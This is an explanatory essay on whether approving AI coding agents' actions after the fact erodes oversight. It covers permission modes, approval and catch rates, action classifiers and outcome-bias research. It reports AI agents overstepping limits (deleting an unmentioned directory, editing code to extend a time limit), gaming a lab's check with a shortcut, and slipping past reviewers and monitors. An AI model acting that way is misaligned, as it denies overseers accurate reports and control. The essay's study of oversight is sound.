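# Does approving AI agents' actions after the fact lead to more autonomy?

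## What after-the-fact approval of AI agents means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files or making purchases. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. After-the-fact approval means that a reviewer endorses an action the agent has already taken. This is most common in programming, where people increasingly hand over a task, leave, and return to finished work. At the self-driving company Nuro, research agents run overnight and have code changes ready for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

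Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the checkout page of an online shop. The agent finds that files in a neighbouring directory, which nobody mentioned, clash with its fix. It deletes the directory and builds a new one from the project's templates. All the tests pass. The developer reads the agent's summary, skims the list of changed files and accepts the work.

### Three decisions in one acceptance

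A person who approves an AI agent's action after the fact is making decisions about the result, the agent's conduct and what should happen in future, and the right answers can differ.

In choosing whether to keep the result, the developer is deciding what to do now. The old directory is gone, the new one works, and undoing the change would take an afternoon. The developer can sensibly keep the new directory even if deleting the original was reckless.

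Whether the action was sound depends on what the agent could have known before it deleted anything, such as whether the project's version history held a copy or whether someone had edited those files by hand. An action is unsound if the agent should not have taken it given what was known at the time, however it turned out. If the agent checked nothing, it was lucky that the tests passed. An agent may also check everything it reasonably could and still break a system that no document mentioned. The developer should then throw out the result but has no reason to fault the agent's conduct.

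An AI agent can produce an acceptable result without following the required method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology lab that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab's method is to average the speeds of each fly and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the final numbers fell within the permitted margin and passed the lab's test. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

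Permitting future actions goes further than approving a past one. Even a sound deletion may be a poor precedent, because this directory held only generated files and the next one may not. Before letting an agent delete directories without asking, developers need some idea of how often such deletions go wrong and how much damage a bad one does, and they can learn very little about either from one good outcome. Standing permission covers future actions of a certain kind, so that no one is asked each time. Approval creep occurs when standing permission grows out of accumulated approvals without anyone separately deciding that the growth is justified.

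Anthropic, the US company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, built a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when the classifier let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the action as dangerous but mistaken something the user had said or approved earlier for consent to it. A similar problem arises in law with ratification, in which a principal later adopts an unauthorised act and is then bound as if they had authorised it.

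### Four points at which people oversee an agent

An agent of this kind combines a language model with software that can act. The user states a goal, the model plans the steps, and the software carries them out. The model revises the plan when it meets errors. Passi and Singh argue that users delegate discretion as well as labour, because the agent chooses the procedure. The checkout agent, for example, chose to delete a directory as a way to reach the goal, though nobody had told it to.

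People can intervene at four points in this process:

- **Limits set in advance.** Before the work starts, someone decides which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach. Many coding agents run inside a sandbox, a walled-off environment that blocks access to everything else. A sandbox that left the neighbouring directory read-only would have prevented the deletion.
- **Prior approval.** The agent stops before a specific action and waits for permission. The developer would have seen the delete command before it ran.
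- **Monitoring during the work.** Someone watches the agent's steps as they happen and can interrupt or redirect it.
- **Review afterwards.** Someone examines the output, and perhaps the record of how the agent produced it, once the work is finished.

A reviewer who intervenes later has more to check and can prevent less. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents asked to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer was just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their steps would have meant reading 7,230 words. A reviewer who checks only the answer does far less work, but would have approved the fruit-fly analysis.

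Organisations normally combine the four. OpenAI (2026) describes running its coding agent, Codex, inside a sandbox and requiring approval for actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. It also describes logging users' prompts, approval decisions and the results of each tool the agent used, so that its security team can later reconstruct what happened. The importance of after-the-fact approval depends on how much the other three have already ruled out.

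### What current tools let people approve

Before Claude Code runs a project's tests in its manual mode, it shows the user the command and asks for approval. Anthropic's documentation lists four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. A plain yes is the narrowest permission, since it covers only that one command.

Other approvals last for a session. In Codex, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action until the session ends. Claude Code treats permission to modify files the same way.

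"Always allow" approves future actions as well as the current one. If a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the program saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. The rule can also cover more than the command shown. For example, approving one run of the tests this way permits any command that starts with the same words. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, a guide to its code editor VS Code, describes similar options, which can apply an approval to the current session, the project or all future sessions.

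The most permissive option is full auto-approve. Codex can be set never to stop for approval, and OpenAI calls this "full access" when it is combined with no sandbox. The code editor Cursor calls its version "Run Everything". Claude Code's equivalent is a mode that bypasses permissions, and 25% of interactive sessions started in it, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

These products now offer automatic review as a middle option between asking a person and asking nobody. A second model judges the riskier actions instead of the user. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026 and has since extended it to interactive sessions on every plan. People who keep the default make far fewer decisions before the agent acts and do more of their own checking at the end.

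In the checkout case, what happened to the directory would have depended on the mode. In manual mode, the developer would have been asked to approve the deletion. In auto mode, the classifier would probably have blocked it if no copy existed, since Anthropic's documentation lists irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session among the actions blocked by default. A third mode, "accept edits", is meant for people who prefer to review changes afterwards, and it lets the agent delete files inside the project's working directory without asking. The developer would then review a comparison of the code before and after, which normally omits files that were never tracked in the version history and so can't be restored from it.

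None of these products creates a saved rule when a user accepts finished work. Someone has to grant standing permission by choosing an option or editing a setting. So if approval creep happens, it happens mostly through people's decisions. For example, a developer who has accepted forty good results might click "don't ask again" on the next prompt, or a manager might loosen the settings because of a long run of approvals.

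### Approval rate, catch rate and false alarms

The manager's reasoning has official support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers use data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. Their report on managing agents accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The recommendation seems reasonable, provided the data measure the agent's performance. But the figure most readily available to organisations is the approval rate, the share of reviewed actions that reviewers endorse, which depends on the reviewer as well as the agent.

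Two other quantities are needed to separate them. The catch rate is the share of unsound actions that reviewers flag. A false alarm is a flag on a sound action, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions that reviewers flag. Here are three imaginary teams, each reviewing 1,000 actions:

| | Excellent agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer | Poor agent, reviewer who flags at random |
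|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound actions | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Unsound actions flagged | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sound actions flagged | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Approval rate** | **99%** | **99%** | **99%** |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Unsound actions approved | 0 | 90 | 99 |

All three teams report the same 99%. Write *u* for the share of actions that are unsound, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then

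approval rate = 1 − [*uc* + (1 − *u*)*f*]

An approval rate of 99% means that the bracket equals 0.01. This gives only one equation for three unknowns, so a low *u* with a high *c* fits as well as the reverse. Reviewing a million actions would measure the approval rate very precisely but still would not determine the three unknowns.

An approval rate does not show how good the reviewer is. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, though its reviews took place before the actions. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and an automatic reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99%. To find out how good the reviewer was, the team tested it separately on invented cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and it correctly refused 90.3% of them.

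An approval rate doesn't show how often human reviewers catch dangerous actions, because reviewers with nearly the same approval rate can have very different catch rates. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a coding study, it replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. One likely reason is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. The testers had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers working on real projects may catch more. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic alternative to human approval.

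A high catch rate is not enough either, since a reviewer who flags everything catches everything. Anthropic's engineers had to balance missed oversteps against false alarms when they built Claude Code's classifier. Its quick first stage caught 93.4% of a set of real overstepping actions but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic found that adding a slower second stage to re-examine flagged actions lowered the catch rate to 83% and the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. Over 10,000 ordinary actions, that would reduce needless interruptions from 850 to 40. The catch rates are rough because the set held only 52 overstepping actions.

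### Who decides which actions were unsound

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many actions were unsound, including those no reviewer noticed. In ordinary work nobody has that number, so researchers plant errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. But planted errors tend to be blatant, because the experimenters need everyone to agree that they are errors. Reviewers' record on them may not show how well they would judge a less clear-cut case like the deleted directory.

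The alternative is to collect real examples, but then reviewers again set the standard. Anthropic drew its 52 overstepping actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set could not include unsound actions that went smoothly and that nobody noticed, which are the ones that matter most for after-the-fact approval.

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier describe the same difficulty in European law in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Showing that this bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the overseer would have decided without it, and often no one does. They borrow an example from research on hiring software. A provider sets a fairness rule that each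 group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result is unfair by the provider's rule. The overseer may still judge it fair because so few people are involved, and discrimination law may apply a different test from either. Laux and Ruschemeier add that in court proceedings, one legal procedure can be checked only by another legal procedure.

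Some agents' actions are easier to judge than others. The biology lab had an agreed method, so once the team saw what the agent had done with its one fly, they could say that it was wrong. The checkout case is less clear. One experienced developer might call the deletion sound because the version history held a copy, while another might call it unsound because the request never covered that directory. If the reviewer approved it, the two would also disagree about whether the reviewer had missed anything.

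The remaining evidence is indirect and concerns how people reviewed. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely prove bias, and they expect legal disputes to depend on expert testimony about the conditions of oversight, including time stamps that might reveal lapses of attention. If a reviewer accepts a thousand-line change four seconds after opening it, that is good evidence that nobody read it, but it doesn't show whether the change was sound.

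## Three views of what repeated approval does to oversight

A developer who approves one deletion after glancing at the summary probably does little harm, but coding agents need such judgments many times a day, and people disagree about how repeated approval affects oversight. Some think it loosens control more than the agent's conduct justifies. Others think people loosen control because the agent has given them good reason to. A third view is that the timing of approval matters less than whether reviewers pay attention, have a reason to object and can see what the agent did.

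### Drift

The drift argument has three premises:

1. Reviewers endorse completed actions more readily than the actions deserve.
2. People then treat those endorsements as evidence that the agent is reliable, or as permission for it to do the same again.
3. People widen permission more easily than they withdraw it.

If all three hold, approval creep gives an AI agent more autonomy than its conduct justifies. Several authors make parts of this argument, but none makes all of it.

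Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, which is one reason to think that reviewers endorse too much. When most of the work is right, people become complacent and miss the exceptions. The exceptions may not be visible in the finished output. When Sakana AI tested a system for automating scientific research, some experiments ran past the time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only a completed experiment would have had no reason to object.

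Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Routine approvals encourage quick, automatic judgments. People who delegate a task also get less practice at it, so they are less able to recognise a rare failure. Some of the evidence comes from essay writing and other uses of AI without agents, so it supports the general mechanism better than the claim about agents. Both works explain why reviewers overlook problems, but neither claims that people judge an action more leniently because it is already complete.

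Endorsement can then turn into trust. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applies Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance to AI. An organisation skips a precaution, nothing goes wrong, and skipping it becomes normal. Rehberger sees companies letting unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, then dropping human oversight because "it worked last time". The main worry here is attackers, and a record without incidents is especially poor evidence of safety against them, because perhaps nobody has tried an attack yet.

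Mitchell and colleagues also worry about people treating approvals as evidence of success, but their concern is training. If a tired reviewer approves quickly and developers train the model on that approval, the model can learn to produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which reviewers would approve even more readily. This loop could make approvals less trustworthy without giving the agent any new permission.

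Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as evidence that the user wants the tool to decide the same way in future, because the clicks may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. Researchers are already designing tools that learn from such decisions. Hedwig, for example, uses developers' past decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. With a tool like that, approvals could give an agent more autonomy without anyone changing a setting.

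There is a good case that permission is easier to widen than to withdraw, though none of these authors argues it at length. Granting standing permission takes one click and immediately removes an interruption. To withdraw it, someone has to remember that it exists, find the setting and put up with the interruptions again. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. Another found individual requests easy to understand but, after bypassing permissions, was no longer sure what the agent was doing. Someone who is unsure what the agent is doing is unlikely to see evidence that would justify withdrawing its permission.

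If nobody withdraws permission once it is granted, an agent can drift toward more autonomy even when reviewers judge perfectly. Suppose a team permanently lets an agent delete directories without asking once reviewers flag nothing in a batch of 20 deletions. Each deletion has an independent 1 in 20 chance of being unsound, which is far too high. If reviewers catch every unsound deletion, the chance that they flag nothing in a batch is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the agent has about a 99% chance of getting permission within ten batches. If they catch only half, the chance per batch rises to 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, so the agent will probably get permission sooner.

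### Earned trust

People who hold the second view are not worried when users relax as an agent does well, because workplaces depend on this kind of trust. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits he no longer reviews every line that coding agents write, even for production software. He compares this with his time as an engineering manager. If another team gave him an image-resizing service, he would read the documentation, start using it, and look at the code only if something seemed wrong.

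The comparison makes him uneasy because Claude Code, unlike a team, has no professional reputation. He accepts much of both views, since he thinks the agent has been "proving itself" anyway, but also that each success he didn't monitor carries a risk that he will trust it at the wrong moment.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes the fullest case for earned trust. It reports that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users, yet also interrupt it more. Anthropic thinks the gradual change suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". New users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs correcting. On this account, experienced users have changed how they supervise but have not necessarily stopped. On complex tasks,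 Claude also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

Anthropic infers that people allow models less autonomy than the models could handle, which is nearly the opposite of the drift argument's conclusion. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Over a period in which Anthropic's own staff intervened less, Claude Code succeeded more often on their hardest tasks. Outside tests also suggest that models can complete much longer tasks than people usually give them.

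Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require people to approve every action, which would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters. It urges developers to give users a trustworthy view of what agents are doing and simple ways to redirect them.

Anthropic sells the agent, and its data can't show whether users' approvals were right. An agent that can finish harder tasks may still delete directories nobody mentioned. The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous, because experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people also interrupt when Claude is slow or they already have what they need. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that supervising by interruption "too is fallible", since users must be technical and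 attentive enough to notice the agent going off course. Software is also unusually easy to test, and Anthropic expects that trust may grow more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

A more cautious version of the view would tie permission to measured performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for autonomy to be "earned rather than granted by default". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that organisations could set minimum standards of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into real use, much as aircraft need certification before entering service.

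Other proposals specify how an agent could lose autonomy it has gained. *Soei* (2026) sets out five levels, from an agent that only suggests code to one that merges and deploys it within a policy. An agent is demoted automatically when tests or production evidence worsen past a threshold. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) treats each skill separately, so the checkout agent's good record of fixing bugs would not entitle it to delete directories. An agent is promoted in a skill only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, and is demoted automatically when quality falls.

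Anthropic agrees with the drift argument that good experience leads people to widen permission, but disputes that they approve more than they should. These schemes make permission harder to gain than to lose, which would reverse the pattern described in the drift argument, where permission is harder to withdraw than to grant. The schemes would still fail if an organisation promoted agents based on their approval rates, because lenient reviewers would then promote an unreliable agent.

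### Attention, incentives and information

People who doubt that timing is the main problem can point to the poor record of prior approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises earlier security research, which found that few people pay attention to or understand permission screens when installing software. People also accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, says much the same about human approval of AI systems, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

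Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explains how asking for more approvals could make a system less safe. A reviewer can read five requests a day carefully, but one who gets five hundred may approve a dangerous request by reflex after hundreds of harmless ones. In Turan's model, reviewers are fully reliable up to a certain number of requests, then get steadily worse until their reliability reaches a minimum. Dangerous actions go through unseen if the system refers too few to reviewers, and referring too many tires the reviewers, so the safest policy is to refer some actions but not all. Turan assumed the rate at which reviewers tire and did not measure it in people, so the model shows that fatigue could have this effect but not how large the effect is in practice.

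Incentives can undermine review both before and after an agent acts. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the amount of work completed has a reason to approve it at either point. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues often approved permission requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Another, describing a job with a three-hour deadline, spoke of reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from the output they approve, and that organisations drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

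Reviewers also need to know what to look for. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. In the biology lab they studied, one task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that overlooks this when moving data between the two languages can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, so a reviewer who doesn't think to check the alignment will miss the error both during the work and afterwards.

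Later review has one advantage over prior approval because the reviewer can see what happened instead of having to predict it. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study approved an action, and the agent did something other than what the practitioner expected. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the system executes. People approving single steps may also miss their combined effect. Copying a customer list into a shared folder may look harmless, and so may making that folder public, but together they publish the list. A record of the whole session would show both steps.

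Passi and Singh consider live monitoring even harder than review afterwards, because people must interpret the same flood of information in less time. But they still think timing matters, since a reviewer may discover a failure only when it is too late to undo. The third view is therefore more convincing about how well people judge than about how much harm they can prevent.

The number of decisions people make may matter more than when they make them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before work starts instead of approving dozens of separate actions. The user gives approval in advance either way, but in Plan Mode they make one considered judgment about strategy, where Anthropic finds that users most want a say.

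People who hold this view can accept that reviewers approve too much, but they deny that this happens because the action is already complete. If they are right, a long run of approvals given before the agent acts could cause drift too, and asking people earlier would not prevent it.

### Four questions that divide the views

Ordinary behaviour rarely shows which view is right. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times, which looks like earned trust. The same person also stopped caring about permission requests once they became familiar, and said there was no way to go through them all. A log of that person's approvals would show that oversight had loosened, but not why.

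Four questions would help to separate the views. The table gives the answer that best fits each.

| | Drift | Earned trust | Timing is secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does knowing the outcome tilt judgment? | Yes, good results hide unsound actions | Not much, and good results are fair evidence about the agent | Perhaps, but less than inattention or missing information |
| Does the reviewer's tie to the actor tilt it? | Yes, people excuse work they are involved in | Not much, since users want to catch errors that would hurt them | Yes, before the action as well as after |
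| Do approvals become permission? | Yes, faster than the agent's conduct justifies | Yes, and they should if the agent is reliable | Sometimes, including prior approvals |
| Is prior approval better? | Yes, because there is no result yet to sway the reviewer | Not for every action | Only if reviewers have the attention, incentives and information to judge |

A good result is some evidence that an agent is good, so reviewers can reasonably take it into account. Outcome bias is the narrower error of judging a decision by its result when that result gives no information about what the decider could have known. Researchers can test for it by showing people the same action with different results.

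The reviewer's tie to the agent could make the review more lenient or more strict. The developer in the checkout case chose the agent, wrote the request and left it to run, so calling the deletion reckless would mean accepting some of the blame. But the developer also has a reason to be strict, because they will have to deal with any broken code. Comparing involved reviewers with independent ones would show which motive is stronger.

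Biased approval causes drift only if people rely on past approvals when setting permissions. Otherwise, the harm is limited to approving bad work. When approvals do lead to wider permissions, the drift and earned-trust views disagree about whether the agent deserves them.

A fair test of prior approval would give people who review actions beforehand and people who review them afterward the same actions and the same amount of time. It would also have to separate the effect of knowing the result from the effect of having a fuller record, because later reviewers usually have both.

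## Whether knowing the outcome makes reviewers approve

In the checkout case, the developer already knew that the tests had passed when judging the deletion. Experiments on outcome bias suggest that this may have influenced the developer's judgment, though most of them concern decisions made by people.

### The same decision with different results

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiments. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated decisions in 15 medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3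 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable).

The physician knew the same things in both versions, so the ratings should have matched. They averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Among 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in outcome, students rated the success higher in 44% and the failure higher in 9%. The rest were ties, partly because each student saw both versions and many repeated their earlier answer.

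Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should have affected their ratings, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the result, but all four had rated the successes higher on average than the failures.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, a much larger sample than the earlier twenty students. Each person saw only one version, which is closer to ordinary review, where people learn only what actually happened. On average, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision instead, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

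Psychologists often measure such gaps with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Here *d* was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.10 means that about 78% of the time, a random person who read about the success would rate the decision higher than a random person who read about the failure. For a *d* of 0.77, the figure is about 71%, and with no outcome bias it would be 50%. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports a similar effect, *d* = 0.73, in 409 people.

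Aiyer and colleagues also looked separately at the 44 people who said they definitely or probably shouldn't consider the outcome. Even they rated the decision higher after a success (*d* = 0.64), though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Most of the other participants thought the outcome should count, so an organisation that tells reviewers to ignore results may first have to persuade them that results are a poor guide.

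Ratings after a failure still averaged above zero, so on the whole people thought the operation had been the right choice. But someone reviewing an AI agent's work usually has to accept or reject it. A shift like this would change few verdicts on actions that are obviously fine or reckless, and more on doubtful ones like the deleted directory.

One possible explanation is that participants suspected the physician knew more than the case described. Baron and Hershey therefore tested simple gambles decided by a roulette wheel, where nobody could have known more. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. They also rated taking the $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

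Another explanation is that knowing the result draws people's attention to the arguments that fit it. A death on the operating table brings the risk of surgery to mind, even though the risk was the same for the patient who lived. Baron and Hershey asked people how much each argument mattered. People gave more weight to arguments that fit the result when they judged physicians' decisions, but not when they judged patients' decisions or medical tests, so attention explains at most part of the bias.

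### When a result is fair evidence

It is often sensible to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey point out that the result can provide a clue when a judge may not know everything the decision-maker knew. If all anyone knows about a space shuttle is that it crashed, bad decisions are a reasonable first guess. People can also learn about future risks from results. A player who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns something about how many are red, but would learn nothing new from an ordinary deck if each card were put back. Outcome bias occurs when a judge already has all the relevant information and the result still affects the judgment.

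Reviewers of AI agents seldom have all of it, so the developer in the checkout case can reasonably take some comfort from the passing tests. How much depends on how often unsound actions cause visible trouble. Suppose 10% of an agent's deletions are unsound. An unsound deletion breaks something 20% of the time, and a sound one does so 2% of the time. If nothing breaks, the chance that a particular deletion was unsound is

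(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 8.3%

The good result lowers the reviewer's suspicion only from 10% to 8.3%, whereas a failure would raise it to 53%. With these numbers, a reviewer should become much more suspicious after a failure but hardly more lenient after a success. If the agent's record shows that it never checked for a copy, the passing tests shouldn't change the verdict on that deletion.

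A long run of good results is better evidence, but mainly of how often deletions cause visible damage. It would support the earned-trust view if visible damage were all that mattered. It is weaker evidence of whether the agent checks before deleting, which will matter when the agent reaches a directory with no copy.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of trust in automation, distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias. With hindsight bias, people who learn the result come to think it was more likely all along, whereas with outcome bias they change their view of how good the decision was. After the tests pass, a developer with hindsight bias might think the deletion was never very risky, while one with outcome bias might accept that it was risky and still call it a good decision.

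Hindsight bias and outcome bias can add up. Baron and Hershey told participants the 8% death rate to limit hindsight bias. The developer gets no figure for how often such deletions go wrong, so a good result can make the risk look smaller and the decision look better.

### Experts and near misses

Experts show the effect too. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where something had gone wrong. Each case had a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers didn't know the purpose of the study. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

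Every case ended badly for the patient, so the study compares bad results with worse ones and can't show how the experts would have judged the same care if nothing had gone wrong. Some of the shift may also have been reasonable, because reviewers may have taken a permanent injury as a sign of a mistake that the case summary left out.

Research on near misses covers the cases that matter most for approval, in which a poor decision turns out well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. If reviewers treat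 AI agents the same way, a deletion that did no harm only because a colleague happened to have a copy would look like an ordinary success.

In further studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had learned of near misses then chose riskier options. They felt safer, though they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely. A developer could likewise believe that deleting directories without checking often goes wrong, and still feel comfortable letting the agent do it again.

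How people interpret a near miss seems to affect how they judge risk. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate danger when they see near misses as disasters that did not occur. The title of that research, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, suggests that a near miss can also make people more careful.

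Two of Baron and Hershey's experiments tested whether results affect how much people trust a decision-maker in future. In one, participants predicted the competence of physicians who made the decision but left the surgery to others. They rated physicians whose cases went well only about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale.

The other experiment comes closest to testing standing permission. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The classmate drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. The students then said whether they would let the classmate make the next two choices, and whether they still would if it cost them money.

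In the version where the classmate tried the unknown deck first, 13 students became more willing to hand over the next choices after the classmate won twice, and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing classmate had chosen better. The classmate switched decks after the first draw in both cases, which made sense only after a losing black card, because a winning red card is a reason to draw from the unknown deck again.

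So two lucky draws could earn someone more authority than better decisions did. But the stakes were small and imaginary, and 67 of the 111 students didn't change their minds. Aiyer and colleagues mention a similar finding from finance, where results affected people's trust in those who invested for them even when the results were due to chance alone.

### When outcome bias increases approval

Outcome bias makes people judge actions more harshly after bad results and more kindly after good ones, so it doesn't always favour approval. Whether it favours approval depends on how often unsound actions end well.

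Let *a* be the chance that a reviewer would approve an unsound action without knowing the result. Suppose that a good result raises this chance by *g* and a bad one lowers it by *b*. If a share *h* of unsound actions end harmlessly, as far as the reviewer can tell, then the reviewer approves unsound actions at an average rate of

*a* + *hg* − (1 − *h*)*b*

Outcome bias therefore increases approval of unsound actions only when *hg* is greater than (1 − *h*)*b*, which is the same as

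*h* > *b* / (*g* + *b*)

Knowing the outcome makes reviewers approve more unsound actions only if enough of those actions end harmlessly. That share must be more than half if good and bad results sway reviewers equally, and more than three-quarters if bad results have three times the effect.

For example, knowing the outcome might raise a reviewer's chance of approving an unsound deletion by 10 percentage points when the result is good and lower it by 30 when the result is bad. If 90 out of 100 unsound deletions do no visible harm, the reviewer approves about 9 more of the harmless ones and 3 fewer of the harmful ones, a net gain of 6 approvals. If only 60 are harmless, the reviewer approves about 6 more harmless ones and 12 fewer harmful ones, a net loss of 6.

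*g* and *b* can't be estimated from these experiments because, as Aiyer and colleagues note, neither their study nor the original included people who judged the decision without learning the result. The 1.36-point gap for the physician could have arisen because success raised ratings, failure lowered them, or both. The difference matters a great deal for the drift argument. If only failure changes ratings, *g* is zero, so reviewers judge lucky actions as they would have without knowing the outcome, and outcome bias never makes them approve more than they otherwise would.

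The value of *h* will vary with the work. Many of a coding agent's unsound deletions may do no harm because a copy exists. Others do harm that appears only after the review, and these also count as harmless here because the result looked good at the time. For example, an agent might delete a backup six months before the disk fails. Someone will probably notice a payment to the wrong supplier sooner. No study appears to have measured *h* for AI agents.

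Even when approvals don't increase overall, outcome bias changes which actions reviewers approve. They reject more of the actions that did damage, whether or not those actions were sound. The unsound actions they approve are then mostly ones that happened to do no damage, so anyone who later consults the record to decide whether to grant standing permission will find few signs of trouble.

### How closely people look after a good result

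The experiments with surgery and gambles gave participants all the facts. A person reviewing an AI agent's work has to look for the facts, and has much less reason to do so after a good result. Baron and Hershey observe that people seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect but passed the automatic checks in two, and failed the checks in the other two, where a comment pointed to the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

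Participants found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. One participant said of the test cases and the checks, "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

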